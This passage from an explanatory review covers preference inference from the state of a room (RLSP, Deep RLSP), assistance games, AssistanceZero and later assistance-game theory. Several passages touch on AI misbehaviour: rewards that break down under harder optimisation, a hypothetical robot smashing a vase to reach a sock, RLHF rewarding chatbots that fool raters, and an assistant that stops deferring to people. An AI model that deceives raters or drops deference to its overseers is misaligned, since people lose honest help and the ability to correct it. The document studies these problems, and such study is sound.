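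The researchers' check in the gridworlds supports this. AverageFeatures failed on several of the tasks, while Deep RLSP matched RLSP. But this shows that the simulated past matters only in small worlds, where the exact algorithm already worked. The MuJoCo tests show that backward simulation can run in continuous worlds, though a cruder method sometimes did better on those tasks. A convincing test would need a large world in which people had changed some things and left others to chance or physics, and none of these experiments had one.

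### Where it broke down

Beyond ten steps, errors in the backward simulation compounded. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so a small mistake soon leads to states unlike anything in the training data, where the models are even less accurate. If, hypothetically, 5% of backward steps went irrecoverably wrong, about 60% of ten-step simulations would avoid such an error, but only 8% of fifty-step simulations would. Ten steps of a simulated leg's movement is also much shorter than the weeks or years over which people arrange a house.

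Lindner and Shah did not have to learn the forward dynamics, because they had the simulator. When they tried learned forward models, the resulting policies did not transfer to the real simulator. This is a serious problem for the intended use, because a household robot has no perfect simulator of the household. Lindner and Shah think their simple ways of learning features and models are unlikely to work in much bigger environments or on real robots, and they hope that progress elsewhere in model-based reinforcement learning will help.

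Some of the inferred rewards also gave worse behaviour when the researchers optimised them harder. During training, the forward policy improves only a little on each version of the reward, so the reward only has to be sensible in the states that policy visits. A stronger optimiser can reach other states that the reward wrongly scores highly. Training to convergence after every update might help, but the method already takes a lot of computation because it repeatedly retrains the forward and inverse policies along with the reward.

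In these experiments, the robot could use the inferred policy even when the inferred reward was bad, because the "human" and the "robot" were the same simulated body. Alice's robot has different limbs and different work to do, so it can't use her policy as its own and needs the inferred reward instead. Because the method produces reasonable imitations but fragile rewards, it suits imitation better than the problem in the thesis.

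The algorithm also assumes that one person made the room the way it is. Suppose one occupant of a shared house opens the window whenever they pass and another shuts it. Whether the robot finds the window open depends on who came by last. If it models a single Alice, it can at best infer that she mildly prefers the window as it found it, or that she has no preference, when in fact two people have strong, conflicting preferences. Lindner and Shah list learning from several people as an open question, and it is hard to see how a robot could learn each person's preferences from a single final state without knowing who did what.

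### Later work on inference from scenes

The most direct successor is the algorithm by Chandra and colleagues. They criticise RLSP for being highly sensitive to the horizon and drop the fixed horizon. Their simulation chooses at random, at each step back, whether to go further, then reweights the results so that stopping early introduces no bias. They also allow the robot to see Alice partway through a plan, whereas RLSP would treat the half-chopped vegetables as a finished product. In one test, a fire alarm forces someone to leave while spelling a word with letter blocks, and the algorithm infers the word, and which blocks the person had touched, from what is left on the table. With ten sampled paths per goal, its answers across several such tasks correlated strongly with those of 200 people.

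This is good evidence that imagining pasts leads to conclusions close to those people reach when they look at a scene. It helps less with the vase example, because Chandra and colleagues consider agents with one goal, such as reaching a gem, and check each possible goal in turn. A long list of mild preferences about what should stay unbroken does not easily fit this form.

Recent work on household robots mostly ignores the past. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) collected arrangements of pantries, fridges and other storage places from 72 people online, removed some objects and tested whether several programs could put them back where that person would. A program that used only the current arrangement put 37% of objects in the right place. Their own program, which also gave a language model earlier arrangements by the same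 person, placed 59% correctly. The gap overstates the value of the extra evidence, because the first program had no language model and the second used a version of GPT-4 from 2023. In well-filled spaces, the program that used only the current arrangement made about as many errors as a language model working from one earlier arrangement. A single state can evidently hold a fair amount of information about where things go if it contains enough objects.

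In *OMAR*, Kreis, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave a newer language model a description of a shelf and had a robot arm place an unfamiliar product where it fitted the existing order. On simulated shelves several rows deep, the robot's placements scored 63% for similarity to their neighbours, against 53% for a method that checked only whether the object would physically fit. Software had generated these shelves, so their order didn't reflect any person's preferences. The robot continues whatever order it finds, much as AverageFeatures does, and would presumably continue an accident too. Ramachandruni and Chernova report that stray placements, such as a coffee mug in the fridge, mislead their program. A model of how Alice acts that allows for mistakes at least offers a way to discount such placements.

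Language models supply general knowledge about how people keep their kitchens, which Deep RLSP had to do without. This knowledge reduces the need to infer every custom from one room, although a custom is only a first guess at what a particular household wants. Meng and Carreno-Medrano (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, address the related problem of which features to use. They describe arrangements by four reasons people have for them: an item fits the space, it is within easy reach, it sits with things used for the same task, or it is where people would expect it. A planner given participants' priorities among these reasons produced arrangements close to the participants' own. A person can check and correct these features, unlike the numbers inside an autoencoder.

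A photograph may contain too little information to recover what actually happened. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) calls inference about the past from ordinary images "structurally underdetermined" and adds heat and ultraviolet sensing, which pick up traces of touch that last for seconds or minutes. RLSP averages over many possible pasts, so it does not have to identify the true one, but the extra traces could still narrow the range. They would help infer what Alice did just before the robot arrived, but hardly anything about the years before that.

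Marklund and colleagues adopt the premise of the thesis, citing the 2019 paper, but use it to define a catastrophe by how much of the benefit of past human activity an AI system undoes. In their example gridworld, the value of the future without the system is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the state people have already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. A robot that protected only the observed state could still interfere with those improvements.

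## Using the inferred reward to decide what to do

Suppose Alice's room is a mess when the robot arrives, with clothes on the floor. She could have tidied it and didn't, so the reward that best explains the room gives tidiness little weight, or even a slightly negative one. A robot that maximised this reward would leave the clothes where they were. Shah calls this "status quo bias" in the thesis abstract. The inferred reward tends to strongly favour the observed state, because the method assumes that Alice has already made the room the way she wants it.

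RLSP makes the bias worse than it needs to be. Shah and colleagues let the reward depend on the state of the world but not on the action, so their model ignores the effort of tidying and counts only the time it takes away from other things Alice values. If Alice would love a clean room but is exhausted after work, she therefore looks much like someone who doesn't mind the mess, although a tireless robot should treat the two very differently.

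### Hunger, accidents and habits

The objection about hunger and traffic accidents that Chauhan put to Shah raises the same problem as the messy room, on a larger scale. Accidents are easier to handle because the exact gradient in RLSP doesn't treat bad luck as a choice. On hunger, Shah's reply about trucks and cargo ships assumed a robot that could see the whole world, but a household robot sees only one kitchen. An empty fridge there could belong to someone who is poor, on holiday or about to go shopping.

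The reply also relies on the Boltzmann-rational model of people, which allows for random mistakes. Habitual mistakes, unlike random ones, don't average out over time. Suppose Alice cares enough about clean plates that the model expects her to wash up on 88% of evenings, and she puts it off ten evenings in a row. The chance of this is about 1 in 1.6 billion if she cares and about 1 in 1,000 if she is indifferent. The robot therefore concludes with great confidence that she is indifferent, although she may care about clean plates and just be in the habit of putting off the washing-up.

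Similarly, rich countries may spend little on feeding distant strangers because their citizens care little about them, don't know what would help, or expect the money not to reach them. The model infers that they care little, but spending alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Filan (2020) interviewed Shah about a paper that tried to get a robot to learn people's mistakes along with their goals. Filan noted that a designer can't just program in exactly how people fall short, because nobody knows that either. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), explains that a robot can't infer preferences from behaviour alone, because any behaviour could come from a preference, from a bias that people would show whatever they wanted, or from a mixture. The robot needs some other evidence, such as what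 Alice asks for.

### Combining the room with a request

The gridworld tests added the inferred reward to $\lambda$ times the specified one. An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the inferred reward is +0.5 for each item left on the floor and −2 for a broken vase. Alice asks the robot to tidy up, which gives a specified reward of −1 for each item on the floor and nothing for vases. One sock has fallen behind the vase, and the robot can reach it only by breaking the vase.

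The robot gains $\lambda-0.5$ for each item it picks up. If $\lambda$ is below 0.5, it picks up nothing. If $\lambda$ is above 2.5, it smashes the vase to get the sock. It behaves well between those values, but it can't infer that range from the state of the room.

Shah and colleagues explain that the conflict remains even with the seemingly more principled approach of centring the prior on the specified reward. This prior assumes that Alice's own reward is probably close to the one she wrote down. But she gives the robot a task because she wants something changed in a room she has already arranged, so the two rewards will differ in a predictable way.

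Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest splitting the inferred reward into the task Alice was pursuing and the "frame", which is what she wants kept unchanged meanwhile. The robot would then combine only the frame with its instructions. In the example, this removes the +0.5 for mess and keeps the −2 for the vase, so any positive $\lambda$ below 2 works. If $\lambda$ is too large, Alice still loses her vase. The split would also help if Alice asked the robot to lay the table and it found apples in a basket, because it would not go off to pick more.

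Separating the task from the frame is harder. Shah and colleagues propose modelling several people who have different tasks but share a frame, or one person whose task changes over time. A single room with one occupant may not contain enough evidence for either approach.

Jeon and colleagues offer a way to avoid adding rewards at all. If the state of the room and Alice's request are both choices that reveal her reward, the robot can multiply their likelihoods:

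$$p(\theta\mid s_0,c)\propto p(\theta)\,p(s_0\mid\theta)\,p(c\mid\theta)$$

Here $c$ is the request, and the formula assumes that the room and the request are independent given $\theta$. A demonstration, or pushing the robot away, would add another factor. Suppose the mess is 3 times as likely if Alice is indifferent as if she wants a tidy room, while a request to tidy is 50 times as likely if she wants one. Starting from even odds, the robot should put the odds that she wants a tidy room at about 17 to 1. She didn't mention the vase, so the fact that it is unbroken is still evidence of what she wants.

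That last step depends on what the robot thinks Alice could have said. If it assumes she would always mention a vase she cared about, it will treat her silence as evidence that she doesn't care, and a preference she forgot to mention is lost again. The robot also has to assume how reliably Alice chooses her words and how reliably she arranges her room. These assumptions replace $\lambda$, but they are at least about Alice, so someone could measure whether they are right.

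Shah and Krasheninnikov would prefer the robot to notice when the rewards conflict and ask Alice what to do. But she won't want to be asked about every sock, so the robot has to judge which answers would change its plans and when to wait for them.

### Assistance as a game

In the abstract, Shah proposes a model in which the robot must maximise a reward function that only the human knows. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trace this model, also known as an assistance game, to Fern and colleagues (2014) and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

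Nature first draws a starting state and Alice's reward weights from a joint distribution $p(s_0,\theta)$. Alice sees both, and the robot sees only the state. At each step Alice chooses an action $a_t^H$ by a policy $\pi_H(a^H\mid s,\theta)$, which depends on what she wants. The robot chooses $a_t^R$ from the history of states and actions so far. They share one reward, and a discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less:

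$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t^H,a_t^R;\theta)\Bigr]$$

If Alice's policy is fixed, this becomes a problem for one agent. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the proof to *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. The trick is to treat $\theta$ as a hidden part of the state and Alice as part of the dynamics:

$$P'\bigl((s',\theta)\mid(s,\theta),a^R\bigr)=\sum_{a^H}\pi_H(a^H\mid s,\theta)\,P(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)$$

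The result is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard type of problem in which an agent acts without seeing everything that matters. The robot keeps a belief $b_t(\theta)$, a probability for each possible reward, and updates it whenever Alice acts:

$$b_0(\theta)=p(\theta\mid s_0)\propto p(\theta)\,p(s_0\mid\theta),\qquad b_{t+1}(\theta)\propto b_t(\theta)\,\pi_H(a_t^H\mid s_t,\theta)$$

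The first of these connects the two halves of the thesis. The factor $p(s_0\mid\theta)$ is the likelihood that RLSP computes, so the robot gets its prior belief about Alice from the observed state and revises it using her later behaviour. The prior still favours leaving the mess alone, but a request can now outweigh it.

This works only if the game's starting state can carry information about $\theta$. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) defines an assistance game with one fixed starting state and a separate distribution over $\theta$, so the starting room carries no information about Alice. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses a joint distribution over the starting state and $\theta$, as Laidlaw and colleagues do. The robot also needs a full probability distribution over $\theta$, so the slower, sampling version of RLSP would be better suited than the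 ordinary one.

### Baking a pie while Alice is out

The alternative is reward learning, which splits the work between two modules. One estimates the reward, possibly as a probability distribution, and the other uses that estimate to choose actions. Inverse reinforcement learning usually works this way. Shah stressed to Chauhan that the distinction concerns how the finished system reasons. Methods that train on human feedback could produce either kind of system.

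An assistance game is equivalent to reward learning if Alice can tell the robot things only in an opening phase and the robot then acts without learning anything more. The two designs differ when useful information will arrive partway through the job.

In Shah's example, a robot has to bake Alice a pie while she is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The following numbers are made up for illustration. The three fillings are equally likely, the crust takes 2 steps and the filling 1, and Alice comes home after 3 steps. Asking her takes no time. Finishing the right pie is worth 1, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, and finishing a wrong one is worth 0.

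| Plan | Pie ready after | Chance it is right | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a filling now | 3 steps | 1/3 | 0.24 |
| Wait idle, ask, then bake | 6 steps | 1 | 0.53 |
| Make the crust, ask, then fill | 4 steps | 1 | 0.66 |

The third plan, making the crust before learning which pie the person wants, is best because every pie needs the same crust. Reward learning can't express this plan because the acting module doesn't account for the coming answer. Shah told Chauhan that letting the modules take turns doesn't help, because neither has access to the other's plans. Given three steps to act, the acting module would finish the crust and then choose a filling without waiting for the answer.

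Now suppose there are apples on the counter. If $p$ is the robot's probability for apple, guessing apple is worth $0.729p$ and asking is still worth 0.656, so guessing is better only if $p$ is above 90%. If the robot starts with equal odds on each preference, the apples must be more than 18 times as likely to be there if Alice wants apple pie as if she has either of the other preferences. People keep apples for many reasons, so a bowl of them probably isn't enough evidence. A bowl of peeled and sliced apples might be, because somebody took the trouble to slice them. The robot can also put off the decision, since both plans start with the crust.

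*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* studies a game in which the agent learns the true reward only after a delay. The best policy in this game balances expected reward against the ability to pursue whatever the reward turns out to be. This is a better justification for the caution behind impact penalties, because a robot that expects to learn more about what Alice wants should avoid breaking things she might turn out to care about.

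### Asking less and watching more

The second advantage Shah claims is that the robot asks only questions that matter to its plans. A pure reward learner tries to learn everything about $\theta$. It might start by asking when Alice likes to have dinner, then what colour she would paint the house, and eventually where she would like to hide if aliens came from Mars. A robot that plans and learns together can recognise that the answer to the last question is unlikely to change what it does, and postpone asking until the answer becomes relevant.

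Third, the robot can learn while it helps. It starts with something obvious, such as putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher. Meanwhile, Alice begins gathering ingredients for a pie, and the robot infers what she is making and fetches the mixing bowl and egg beater. A reward learner, by contrast, could watch her bake a whole pie and then help with the next one.

These are advantages of an ideal robot. Shah was clear that the argument compares agents that already solve the mathematical problem optimally and doesn't address how to build them.

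### Hard planning and imperfect models of people

Building them is hard because the robot has to maintain a probability for every reward Alice might have, and plan for everything it might learn about those rewards. Computing an exact solution quickly becomes impractical. Laidlaw and colleagues report that earlier work mostly used about ten possible rewards or fewer, in small gridworlds with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

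The robot's problem is harder if Alice doesn't fully know what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* studied people who have to try something, such as durian, before they know whether they like it. The robot then needs beliefs about Alice's beliefs about her own tastes. The usual POMDP solvers performed poorly, and the project switched to deep reinforcement learning.

The robot also needs an accurate $\pi_H$, which it uses to turn actions into evidence. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Alice's best strategy depends on what the robot currently believes, since she may act partly to inform it. The meaning of any one action then depends on her entire strategy. Habitual mistakes are a problem here too, because a robot that misreads unwashed plates will keep misreading them, and more data will only make it more confident in its error.

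### AssistanceZero and the 2026 guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues made the strongest attempt to show that the planning is manageable. Their assistant helps a human build a house in a Minecraft-based world of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the human knows the design, which is one of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns +1, and each incorrect one earns −1.

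They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, the assistant mostly learned that touching blocks led to penalties, so it built almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action by extending AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, with a neural network that also predicts rewards and the human's next actions. A tree search then uses these predictions to plan.

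The main tests used a simulated human that had learned from recordings of people. Alone, it completed 70.8% of the house with 200 building actions. With an assistant trained using the best version of PPO, it completed 74.1% with 191 actions. With an assistant trained using AssistanceZero, it completed 79.8% with 158 actions, and the assistant built 27% of the house. The assistant had trained with the same simulated human, so these results hardly test what happens when the model of people is wrong. A study with real players did test this. The AssistanceZero assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case, it had built the walls too high. When the player broke a single block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

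This is good evidence that a robot can learn while it helps, with far more possible goals than anyone had tried before. It is less direct evidence for the thesis, because a house blueprint describes something to build, while the hard case for Alice's robot is learning the many things it should leave alone in a room she has already lived in.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for playing an assistance game repeatedly. In each round, the human sees a preference, which may change from round to round, and acts. The assistant sees only the action and responds. They measured success by "assistance regret", the gap between what the pair earned and what the best pair of policies in hindsight would have earned. They also proved fundamental limits on learning optimal assistance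 in an adaptive setting. Each round's reward depends only on that round's preference and actions, so a mistake doesn't directly reduce the reward in later rounds. In real life some mistakes are permanent, such as breaking a vase, so a good average is less reassuring.

### Does the framework suit modern AI?

Shah told Chauhan that AI systems should still reason in the integrated way that assistance describes, but that more mathematical work seemed a less useful way to achieve this. In later online comments, Shah called assistance games a pretty great framework but gave a more specific reason for not working on them: they suit systems built around explicit planning, while scaled-up deep learning searches for a program that performs well in training. Designers don't choose how that program reasons. Many programs would behave the same on the training examples, but only some would be uncertain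 about what people want and try to find out. Shah also worried that a slightly wrong model of people could lead to a badly wrong reward.

Tree search mattered for training the AssistanceZero assistant, but the finished assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues removed the search, completing 80.2% of the house with the simulated human. That score can't show whether the remaining network maintains anything like a belief about the design.

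Laidlaw and colleagues remain optimistic, and propose assistance games as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chatbots on people's ratings. RLHF rewards deception when a chatbot fools raters into approving unhelpful answers, and a system that aims for a high rating on each reply has little reason to ask what the user meant. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the user actually wants, so the system gains nothing by fooling them. This only works if the training process has the right distribution of goals and a good enough model of people. The researchers had a dataset of designs for Minecraft houses, but nobody has an equivalent for human preferences in general.

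The retrospective on *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* is much more pessimistic. By 2022 developers had settled on training a reward model from people's preferences and optimising a network against it. This approach has no human acting alongside the network and doesn't account for people's uncertainty about their own wishes. The retrospective judges assistance games too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory either. AssistanceZero weakens the claim that they are too hard to apply, though building a house in Minecraft is still a long way from applying them to large models.

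In the discussion *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, one critic objected that an assistant would eventually learn all it could from a person and stop deferring to them. A supporter replied that an AI that does good things is enough, and that deference was never the goal. But the supporter conceded that nobody has a satisfactory model of how preferences relate to what a machine can observe. Alice's robot would face that problem as soon as it switched on and observed her room.
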